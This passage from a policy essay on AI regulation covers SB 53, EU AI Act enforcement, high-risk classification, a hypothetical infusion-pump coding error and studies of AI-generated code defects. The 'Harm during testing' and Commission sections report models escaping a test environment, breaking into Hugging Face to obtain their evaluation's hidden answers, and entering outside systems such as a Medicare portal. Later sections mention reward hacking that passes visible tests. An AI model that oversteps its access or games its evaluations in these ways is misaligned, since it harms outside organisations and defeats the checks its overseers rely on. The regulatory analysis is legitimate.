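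None of the three states relies on spending alone. A Michigan bill, HB 4668, comes closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. According to the Reason Foundation, the bill has no compute threshold and covers any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model.

### Harm during testing and internal use

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left an internal test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Next Web reported that the models were trying to get the hidden answers to their own evaluation. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breaches soon afterwards. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had also entered an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and that the Australian government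 didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

A duty triggered by use fits the Hugging Face case poorly, because the models were being tested and no customer was using them. A duty triggered by the developer applies throughout training, testing and internal use, and OpenAI is large enough for SB 53 to cover it. But according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, California said the breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

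The likely reason is the Act's definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model or theft of its parameters counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition also covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and deception that a model uses to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of the bill that amendments had narrowed some of these categories to cases of actual harm. A break-in at another company that injures nobody can therefore go unreported, even though the company responsible is subject to the Act.

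State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits. The governor's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, now wants California to extend it to frontier models in training or evaluation. Under this proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

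That change would deal with a breach like the one at Hugging Face. The Medicare case raises a further problem, because California's incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Even a duty to report there within 15 days would not have ensured that the Australian government learned an agent had entered its portal.

### The European Commission's investigation

The same incidents have raised a different legal question in Europe. The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the EU market.

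By early September 2026, a month after gaining its enforcement powers, the Commission had sent its first requests for information but had not named the recipients, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as the subjects of an investigation into the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

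Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Officially, the Commission has only sent requests and is assessing the replies, a spokesperson said (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has not found that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the law.

Lawyers dispute whether the EU AI Act can be enforced when a model escapes from a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises both sides from Euronews's reporting. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service when the agent had escaped from a test. A Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce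 the Act during testing, but can if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU.

The official's reading would let the Commission act on the Hugging Face breach. But the legality of a careless test would then depend on whether a model happened to get out and whom it reached, and a regulator would have little power to demand better containment beforehand. A company trigger handles this better, provided that the duties cover testing, because they can apply before the developer releases anything.

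### What company-level duties miss

Critics of SB 53 told CalMatters (2025) that its $500 million revenue threshold covers too few companies. A spending trigger would include the start-up in the table but not the efficient newcomer. Open-weight models are a harder problem because anyone can download their parameters. Even if the original developer is large enough to have duties, a small firm can retrain a copy and remove its safeguards without taking on any duties of its own.

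Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller developers, but argue that it would still be necessary because the companies with the most advanced systems would continue to pose distinctive risks. If only a manageable number of smaller firms had a particular dangerous capability, a second company-level regime could cover them. If more firms had it, they say they have no very good answer. They put more weight on making critical infrastructure resistant to attack than on strict controls on possessing or using models, which could threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation.

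Spending is also a poor measure of danger. One developer may waste $1 billion on failed experiments while another builds a more capable model for a third of the cost. Ball and Ramakrishnan respond to the general complaint about proxies by arguing that the law uses them all the time. They expect the leading companies and their budgets to change more slowly than the technology, which would make a spending trigger easier for legislators to keep up to date. This is a good reason to use spending to decide which companies deserve a regulator's attention, but a weak reason to assume that every company below the threshold is safe.

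A developer might also split its research among several companies to keep each one's spending below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts and regulators already have ways to treat connected companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking law. They also think such a split would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers. Even an honest developer could find the accounting difficult, though. If its engineers improve a model while serving paying customers, someone has to decide how much of their salaries and computing costs counts as research.

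A company-level duty provides almost no evidence about a particular artifact, which is its main limitation for the infusion pump. The model's developer could follow its framework exactly and satisfy its Illinois auditor, and the coding agent could still write a dose function that leaves out the factor of 60. Even if that error injured 60 patients, it would fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, because it involves no weapon, no crime committed by the model and no loss of control.

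Good internal security at the developer would give the pump manufacturer some protection against sabotage. An insider who tampered with a model's training could make it write faulty code in rare circumstances, and the faults might reach many products before anyone noticed. Company-level duties can make such tampering less likely.

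## Duties triggered by the use an AI system is put to

The EU AI Act began as a law about uses of AI. The European Commission's 2021 proposal ranked AI systems by risk. The European Parliament and the national governments later amended the proposal to add a chapter on general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The use-based part has four risk tiers.

| Tier | Example | What the Act does | Applies from |
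|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring | Bans it | February 2025, with some additions from December 2026 |
| High-risk | Software that filters job applications | Imposes duties before and after sale | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Transparency | A customer-service chatbot | Requires the provider to make clear that it is AI | August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | A spam filter | Adds almost nothing | – |

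### Two routes to high risk

An AI system can enter the high-risk tier through the product it belongs to or through a list of sensitive uses.

The product route has two conditions. First, the system must be a product covered by one of the product-safety laws in the Act's Annex I, such as a lift, a toy or a medical device, or a safety component of one. Second, the product must require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it against the law before sale.

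The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give two alternative tests for whether an AI system is a safety component. A system passes the function test if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger, as with a camera system that stops a robot when somebody comes too close. It passes the failure test if a fault would endanger people or property, whatever the provider intended. An AI controller that saves fuel in a gas boiler has no safety purpose but is still a safety component if a fault could make the boiler produce carbon monoxide. A controller that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because a fault would at worst cause a cold house or a high bill.

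Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow official standards. The European Commission thinks an AI system in such a product can still be high-risk. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that this reading covers more systems than businesses may have assumed.

Annex III lists the sensitive uses, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only particular uses within each area count. In employment, for example, the list includes software that filters job applications but not software that books interview rooms.

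A system with a listed use can avoid the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm and its role is limited to performing a narrow procedural task, improving work that a person has already finished, flagging departures from past decisions for a human to review, or preparing material for somebody else's assessment. A tool that sorts job applications by language would probably qualify. Any system with a listed use that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but it must record its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

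General-purpose systems don't fit easily into a scheme based on intended purpose. Under the European Commission's draft, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them.

### The 2026 delay and the new definition

The high-risk duties have not started yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Some papers from 2026 still give the old dates. The technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were both late. The Commission had wanted the duties to start once standards and guidance were available, but the Parliament and the governments preferred fixed dates, according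 to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

The delay will have a lasting effect because designs already on the market keep an exemption. If a manufacturer lawfully sells even one unit of an AI-equipped pump before 2 August 2028, it can go on selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

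The regulation also changed the definition of a safety component. The old text left "safety function" undefined, and the European Union feared this would cover too many harmless systems. Under the new text, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems that solely provide convenience, automation or better performance don't count. But the new text keeps the failure test, which overrides this exclusion when a fault would endanger health and safety, so the fuel-saving boiler controller is still a safety component.

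*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments were more cosmetic than real. The change to the definition does seem cosmetic, since most of the difficult cases depend on what happens when a system fails. The change for machinery was more substantial. The EU will now regulate AI in machines mainly through its machinery law, which the Commission must amend to include equivalent AI requirements by August 2028. Medical devices remain directly under the AI Act, although the Commission can exempt them from particular requirements where medical-device law already gives equal protection.

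### Who counts as the provider

Most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must also write instructions for use and complete the conformity assessment before sale. Afterwards, it must monitor the system and report serious incidents.

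The deployer must follow the system's instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee it, watch how it performs and normally keep its logs for at least six months. If the system appears dangerous, the deployer must stop using it and tell the provider.

Duties triggered by a system's use produce evidence that testing the model alone cannot. A provider has to state who will use the system and on whom, then show that it is accurate enough for them. A deployer can report what happens when tired staff use it on a busy night.

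Article 25 deals with companies further down the supply chain. A company takes on a provider's duties if it does any of three things:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the result is still high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

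A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in the conformity assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. This test will be hard to apply to software that changes every few weeks. CERRE stresses how often AI systems change, and the Commission is still preparing guidelines on the subject.

Suppose an employer sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants. If the chatbot's vendor clearly excluded this use, the employer has changed the intended purpose and becomes the provider. If the vendor advertised the chatbot for every kind of office work, the system was arguably high-risk already and the employer is only a deployer. The vendor's wording therefore helps determine which company must assess the system.

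When another company takes over as provider of an AI system, the original provider loses that role but must still help the new one. The European Union has now spelled out this help, which includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider can be fined for failing to give it, but owes none of it if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption may be fair to the original provider, but it does little for job applicants, because an employer who ignored the warning would have all the duties of a provider and no right to the information needed to fulfil them.

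If a manufacturer sells a regulated product under its own name and the product contains a high-risk AI safety component, the manufacturer is the provider of that component, whoever built it.

### How many people a use rule reaches

Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour duties on large developers, object that use-based rules can burden many more people. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have placed duties on businesses that used AI systems in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans, as well as on the businesses that built the systems. Texas eventually passed a much narrower law, HB 149.

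A use-based rule can apply to far more companies than a rule for developers. If one company sells a recruitment tool to 5,000 employers, a rule for developers applies to one company, while a use-based rule that covers both the developer and the employers applies to 5,001. Many of the employers will be small firms without a lawyer or an engineer. They may fill in an assessment form by copying what the vendor told them, which costs money and adds no new information.

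The objection is strongest where the deployer knows little that the provider doesn't. It is weaker where the danger depends on local facts, such as whether anyone at the firm ever overrules the software. It is weaker still for regulated products, because pump and lift manufacturers already employ people to prepare safety assessments. The EU reduces the burden somewhat by giving deployers fewer duties than providers, though a firm can lose that advantage by repurposing a chatbot.

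### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, one cannot ask whether a model is safe without specifying a setting. The case for regulating uses rests partly on this claim.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends emails that trick people into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, while the harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model isn't shown. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails, which would block much honest work. They argue more generally that harm depends on facts about the setting, which a malicious user can withhold from the model. More safety training doesn't supply those facts. They would therefore put most defences at the receiving end of an attack, for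 example in email scanners and lists of dangerous websites.

Narayanan and Kapoor, like Ball and Ramakrishnan, worry that developers can have a reason not to test their models for harmful uses. A developer that discovers its model can aid fraud by writing ordinary emails may have no fix and would have to admit to releasing the model anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outsiders to lead such tests.

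The essay is mainly about misuse, though it says its argument also applies, less strongly, to many accidents. It accepts that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful in any setting and that models should refuse to produce them.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its setting, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't call work on models useless, and they disagree mostly about which level to look at first.

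A ban that took effect in the EU on 2 December 2026 fits O'Keefe's view better. It covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the rule if the system's purpose is to make such images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The EU's suggested safeguards include cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, which both change the model. Others, such as filters and abuse detection, work outside it.

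A model lacks the information to determine whether the person in a picture consented, just as it lacks the information to identify phishing. Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless accept that refusing all nude images is worthwhile, because society loses much less from that than from a model that won't write emails. Whether a model should refuse a type of request therefore depends on how much harmless use the refusal would block, and for dose calculations it would block far too much. A developer can still improve how the model handles units, which would help in every setting.

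The pump case also differs from phishing because the engineer has no reason to hide anything. A coding agent that can read the manufacturer's whole codebase might find that another file supplies the weight in pounds. This makes the 2024 argument weaker for today's agents than for a chatbot that sees one request at a time. But the second pump's touchscreen was designed two years after the function was written, so no agent could have checked the function against it at the time.

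### Upstream and downstream safety

Safety engineers have a well-developed way of examining a product in the setting where people will use it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call this downstream safety in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Upstream safety is the work that developers of general-purpose models do on the models' capabilities before anyone knows all the uses.

Downstream analysis starts from a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm. One of the paper's examples is a wrong dosage rate in a syringe pump. Engineers then work backwards to find the faults that could cause it, or start from a faulty component and work forwards to its effects. One standard method prompts them with guidewords. For the infusion pump, the questions might be:

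- **Omission.** What if the function returns no rate?
- **Commission.** What if it returns a rate when the nurse has cancelled the infusion?
- **Too much.** What if the rate is 28.9 millilitres per hour instead of 13.1?
- **Other than.** What if the nurse has loaded a different drug?

When the engineers consider how the rate could be "too much", they should find the weight in pounds among the causes. They can then add a control, such as a maximum rate for each drug or a second calculation that must agree with the first. They also have to look for common causes, which can make several protections fail at once. If the same coding agent writes both calculations, it may make the same mistake in each, and the comparison won't catch it. McDermid and colleagues expect models trained on the same data to have similar limitations, so using a different model for the second calculation may not help much.

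Upstream safety work focuses on what a model can do. The safety frameworks that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published by early 2025 covered capabilities such as cyberattack and help with biological weapons. Developers test for these and then retrain the model or add safeguards. McDermid and colleagues point out that a capability is not a hazard in the engineers' sense, because its danger depends on where someone uses it. They also note that safety engineers may aim for less than one dangerous failure in a million hours or operations, while tests of models' resistance to misuse were finding failure rates in the tens of percent. Whether such a rate is acceptable also depends on the use.

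It would be hard to assess a general-purpose AI model once and reuse the result for every deployment. Car engineers have a procedure called "safety element out of context", which lets a supplier analyse a part before knowing which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult even for an electric motor, because the analysis must cover every possible arrangement. A car may have one motor at each wheel, one for each front wheel and another on the rear axle, or motors only at the rear. A general-purpose model has far more possible arrangements than a motor.

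The paper proposes that upstream tests identify general ways in which a model goes wrong, and that downstream engineers use the results to work out what each could mean in their product. For example, reward hacking, in which a model passes visible tests without solving the problem, could produce a dose function that is right for the three prescriptions in the test file and wrong for others. An engineer who knew of this tendency would test the function with prescriptions the agent had never seen. McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative and leave the method to future research.

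They think the link matters only for applications derived from general-purpose models, such as a fine-tuned voyage-planning system, and not when people use a general-purpose model directly. That seems too narrow, because the pump engineer uses the agent directly and ends up with software that contains no AI, yet a list of the model's typical coding mistakes would still be useful.

### The pump under the AI Act

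The coding agent is not a safety component, even though it contributed to a safety-critical product and a mistake by it could injure a patient. Under the European Commission's draft, a safety component is, or is meant to be, part of the product, and the agent stayed on the engineer's computer. The draft does cover remote services and software updates, so an AI service that calculated each dose over the internet could count. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft also covers agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. An agent that read prescriptions and set the pump would be a much better candidate than one that only wrote some of the pump's code.

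Writing software for medical devices isn't on the list of sensitive uses, so the list doesn't make the agent high-risk. The manufacturer doesn't become the agent's provider under Article 25 either, because it hasn't turned the agent into a high-risk system. Even if the agent were high-risk for another reason, such as its maker also selling it for ranking job applicants, the assessment would concern job applicants, not doses.

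The function the agent wrote becomes part of the pump, and its failure would endanger the patient. But only an AI system can be high-risk, and the Act's definition requires a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The dose function always multiplies three numbers and divides by two others, so it does not infer anything.

The better reading of the Act is that a function must itself be able to infer something to count as an AI system, and a formula can't, even if an AI system wrote it. Otherwise, the same formula would be an AI system in one pump and ordinary software in another, depending on who wrote it. A lawyer could still argue that the formula falls outside Recital 12's exclusion for systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons", because an AI system wrote it.

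The table compares four ways of using AI in an infusion pump, assuming that the pump needs a third-party assessment.

| What the manufacturer does | Is an AI system part of the pump? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Has a coding agent write the dose formula | No | No |
| Builds in a neural network that sets the rate | Yes | Yes |
| Connects the pump to a remote AI service that sets the rate | Yes, as a remote component | Probably |
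| Adds an AI feature that only chooses the screen's colours | Yes | No, unless a fault could make a warning unreadable |

It makes some sense to treat a neural network more strictly than a formula, because a reviewer can check a formula by hand. But code gets harder to check as it grows. If the agent writes 40,000 lines of ordinary software for the pump, no one person may understand all of it, and the answer in the first row is still no.

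Article 2 extends the Act to providers and deployers outside the EU if the output of their AI system "is used in the Union", but this doesn't close the gap. Suppose the engineer works in Ohio and the manufacturer sells the pumps in Germany. The code is arguably an output, since the Act's definition of an AI system includes "content" among the possible outputs, and the pumps use it whenever they run. But Article 2 only determines whom the Act can apply to, so it doesn't make the agent high-risk or create a duty to examine the code. Recital 22 describes a different problem, in which an EU company hires one abroad to run a high-risk system and send back the results. It also refers to output intended for use in the EU, and the agent's maker may not know where the pumps will go.

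Some duties under the Act remain, but none of them requires anyone to check the formula. The model's provider has the duties that come with supplying a general-purpose model, and a manufacturer that uses the agent in the EU must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI.

### The product rules that still apply

The pump itself is a medical device, and the EU's Medical Device Regulation applies however the manufacturer produced the software. The manufacturer must identify hazards, reduce risks, verify and validate the software, and keep technical documentation. An infusion pump normally also needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for the task. After sale, the manufacturer must monitor the pumps and report serious incidents. (Separate standards for medical-device software set out how much checking the code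 needs.)

These duties apply again when the manufacturer copies the function into the second pump. The manufacturer has to assess that pump with its own touchscreen, including the units in which nurses will enter a patient's weight. The assessment required by product law can reveal the pounds error, which an evaluation of the model or an audit of its developer was unlikely to find. The manufacturer is responsible for an incorrect formula whether an agent, an employee or a contractor wrote it.

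The gap in the AI Act is therefore mainly one of information. If the pump contained a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer would need written agreements with the suppliers of the models, tools and components used in that system, specifying the information and technical access they must provide. That requirement might even cover a coding agent that helped build the system. Because the pump contains only a formula, the Act doesn't entitle the manufacturer to that information or access. If the model's developer discovers, a year after the engineer's session, that the model often leaves out unit conversions, nothing in the Act's high-risk rules requires anyone to warn the pump manufacturer. The manufacturer could ask for such warnings in its contract with the agent's maker, but a small firm that buys the agent on standard terms may have little chance of getting them.

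## How often AI-generated code is defective

The pump manufacturer has to check the dose function whether a person or an agent wrote it. The manufacturer should decide what to look for based on how often AI-generated code is wrong and in what way. Published failure rates range from about 3% to more than 80%, mainly because the studies count different things. Most studies measure security weaknesses, which let an attacker misuse a program, so their results are less informative about ordinary errors such as a wrong infusion rate.

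### Code that works but isn't secure

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested six leading coding agents on 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. They removed the vulnerable code from a project and asked the agent to rewrite it from a description that said what the code should do but didn't mention security. Depending on the task, the agent filled in a function, wrote a whole file or rebuilt a large part of the project. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked, and replayed an attack to see whether the old weakness had returned.

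The agents produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. But the best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure in only 25.1% of tasks, and the others did so in 16.4% to 24.7%. One task involved reading settings from an uploaded archive. The model Kimi-K3 wrote 207 lines, tested them itself and passed all 14 hidden functional tests, but it failed all four security tests because it had used a default option that lets the uploaded file determine what kinds of object the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe version of the same component.

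Wu and colleagues chose places where a dangerous mistake was possible and favoured the harder ones, so these aren't failure rates for everyday code. They didn't give the tasks to human programmers, though most of the tasks exist because a programmer once made the same mistake. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites a much lower figure from another study, in which 4.3% to 6.0% of agents' working patches were vulnerable. That rose to 40.7% when the problem description included a malicious suggestion.

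### Comparison with human code

Results from real projects are less alarming. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) compared pull requests that five agents and human developers submitted to popular open-source projects between December 2024 and July 2025. A pull request is a proposed change that others can review before the project accepts it. Kraishan searched the added lines of 8,933 pull requests for patterns that often signal a weakness, such as a password written into the code, and found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones.

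Kraishan also looked for signs that projects had undone an accepted change within 90 days, and found them for 11.5% of human changes, 6.1% of those from OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those from Devin. The rates for the other three agents didn't differ clearly from the human rate. A buyer would therefore learn more from knowing which agent wrote the code than from knowing only that it was AI-generated.

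The comparison is limited because a pattern search misses flaws that depend on the rest of the program, and people may have given the agents easier work. Contribution size also matters. Claude Code had the highest rate of suspicious patterns, 9.5%, but its pull requests were about eight times as large as the others. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) also matched likely AI-generated code with human code and found that the security differences depended on the programming language. The two studies don't support a general claim that AI-generated code is worse than human code, but they also didn't select projects where a mistake could be fatal.

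### Breaches of coding rules

Makers of safety-critical software often follow restrictive coding rules such as MISRA C++, which comes from the car industry and limits constructs likely to behave unexpectedly. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, asked five chatbots to write a program that detects corrupted data and complies fully with MISRA C++. The programs were 52 to 69 lines long, and a commercial checking tool found 13 to 67 breaches in each.

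Those models are outdated, and the totals exaggerate the problem. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 breaches came from one line of test data. Only one breach of a mandatory rule was in the error-detection code itself, and ChatGPT corrected it when Umer pointed it out.

In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) compare AI-generated code with human-written production code. They took 822 functions from AUMOVIO, a car-parts supplier, and had several models write the same functions from the same specifications. Automated checkers then counted departures from patterns inspired by industry rules. The AI figures below are the lowest and highest model averages.

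| Type of rule | Breaches per function, AI code | Breaches per function, human code |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, C | 1.22–1.80 | 2.45 |
| Architecture, C | 0.54–1.84 | 2.20 |
| Coding, C++ | 1.25–2.88 | 0.84 |
| Architecture, C++ | 0.02–0.24 | 0.06 |

The models scored better than the engineers in C, but according to Zinovyeva and colleagues, this doesn't show that the models' code is safer. A C function often receives the address of some data, and the program may crash if the address is empty. The models routinely added a check for this. The engineers often left it out because they knew that another part of the program had already checked. The tool looked at one function at a time, so it counted the omission as a breach. Redundant checks also use memory and make timing harder to analyse, which matters in a small embedded computer. The study didn't test whether any of the functions worked.

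*Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) ran into a similar difficulty. Its checker reported breaches of mandatory rules in AI-written modules, but it also reported some in the human reference version once the files the module relied on were included. A rule checker can find certain constructs, but it could pass the dose function without a warning even if the touchscreen supplied the weight in pounds.

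### Invented and unchecked packages

Programmers usually install some ready-made software, called packages, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. AI-generated code sometimes includes the name of a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can register that name, upload malicious code and wait for someone to install it.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 answers to programming questions from five models and checked the package names against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were of packages that did not exist. An earlier study of 2024 models found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The one open-weight model in Churilov's test did about as well as the other four, but the best 2026 model was no better than the best 2024 model.

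All five models invented the same 104 package names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. Attackers don't seem to have exploited this much yet, since people registered only about 1% of the invented names within six months. But at least 23 names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, and somebody registered another with malware after the experiment. Churilov tested single answers, whereas an agent that tries to install a missing package will get an error and can correct itself, unless somebody has since registered the name. According to *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the names that small, locally run models invented already existed on PyPI as low-quality or lookalike packages.

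AI coding assistants also install real packages without checking where they came from. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, asked assistants to install research software in 1,920 trials. Many copies of the software came with evidence of their origin, such as a digital signature, and some of that evidence was deliberately wrong. The assistants opened such evidence in nine trials and never ran a command to verify it. In a smaller set of trials with frontier models, the most capable one verified nothing. Shan concludes that the program running the assistant has to do the checking.

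### Model habits and poor fit

Some defects are typical of a model and recur in unrelated programs, while others arise because the code doesn't fit the system it enters. The difference matters for safety duties because a model's developer can test for the recurring defects, but finding the others requires examining the code together with the software around it.

Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, studied 1,050 programs from six models and found strong evidence that models tend to repeat the same weaknesses. They recorded which weaknesses tended to lie behind visible features, such as a login page or an upload button, and used the features alone to predict the weaknesses in a model's other web applications. In 69.4% of the applications, the prediction included at least one weakness that a particular scanning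 tool also found, compared with 10.1% for the same number of random guesses. The patterns also carried over from one kind of application to another, for example from online shops to blogs.

Different models can make the same mistakes. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) gave three models identical requests and found the same types of weakness in the same types of script. This supports McDermid and colleagues' concern about using a second model as an independent check. The overlap is far from complete, though. In Wu and colleagues' test of six agents, the best agent solved 25.1% of the tasks securely, but 44.0% were solved securely by at least one. A second model can therefore catch some of the first one's mistakes, but none of the six agents solved the remaining 56% of the tasks securely.

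*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of how existing code affects the security of the code agents add to it. The study used 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. In both tasks of a pair, the agent had to fill in the same missing code. The only difference was whether similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety check. The share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code lacked the check. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91% to 42%. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, also copied flaws.

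When asked to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. This suggests that a separate review step would help even if the same model did it.

An earlier paper, *SoK* (2025), found almost no such effect. When six models were shown insecure examples, vulnerabilities rose by 1.0% to 5.5%, which could have been chance. The two results may be compatible, because the ETH Zurich group also ran 96 tasks in which the neighbouring programs were only examples that the agent didn't need. In those tasks, flawed neighbours reduced the share of correct and secure programs by 3.4 points compared with no neighbours. Copying seems to become a serious problem when an agent has to build on the code around it, as it normally does in a pump with years of existing software.

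None of these studies shows what share of all defects belongs to each kind. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was 58% when nearby code was flawed and 9% when it was sound, so about five-sixths of the failures depended on the context. But the researchers had picked projects where copying was possible. Kordonsky and colleagues measured how regularly weaknesses recur, not what proportion of them are habits. The two kinds also overlap, because copying nearby code is itself a habit whose results depend on the project.

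The pounds error is a purer example of poor fit because each part of the software works as its author intended. No study here measured errors of that kind. The nearest evidence comes from the agents tested by Wu and colleagues, which did worst when a safe solution depended on an unstated policy, such as what information a program may reveal. They produced working and secure code in 34.3% of attempts involving memory errors but only 0.7% of those involving information exposure. The unit in which a nurse enters a patient's weight could easily go unstated too.

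### Whether instructions or better models help

Reminding a model to write secure code can make a large difference. Wu and colleagues repeated their test with four models after adding one sentence that asked for it.

| Model | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
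| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

Even with the reminder, every model failed on most tasks, and information exposure hardly improved. Instructions can also make code worse. When Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich told agents to follow a project's existing style, the agents copied more of the project's flaws. Warning them not to copy bugs reduced the copying but didn't eliminate it.

Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, tried something more systematic. Software selected security requirements for each task from a maintained catalogue and passed them to the model before it wrote any code. On 59 Python tasks, the share that passed every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0%. The share that passed both the security and the functional tests rose only from 20.3% to 30.5%, a difference of six tasks that could be due to chance. In a direct test on 28 web applications,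 the number of correct and secure solutions went from 17 to 18. (Farinha developed the catalogue and the software, and each experiment used one model and one attempt per task.)

Part of the trouble was that the new code was stricter than the tests expected. In one case, it required a password of at least eight characters, but the test used "pass1". It is debatable whether that counts as a defect. A dose function that rejected any weight above 150 kilograms would catch the patient whose weight arrived as 154, but it would also reject somebody who really weighed 160, so somebody who knows the patients has to choose the limit. A catalogue also helps only with the hazards it contains. In one of Farinha's web applications, none of the 41 requirements covered the weakness the test checked for.

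The evidence on whether newer models write more secure code is mixed. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study in which 45% of AI-generated samples failed security tests and newer, larger models did no better. The ETH Zurich group, citing other work, says that newer generations write fewer vulnerabilities. Both could be true on different tasks. Current models are clearly good at writing code that works, but the 2026 results give a manufacturer little reason to skip a check just because its agent uses the latest model.

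### Human review

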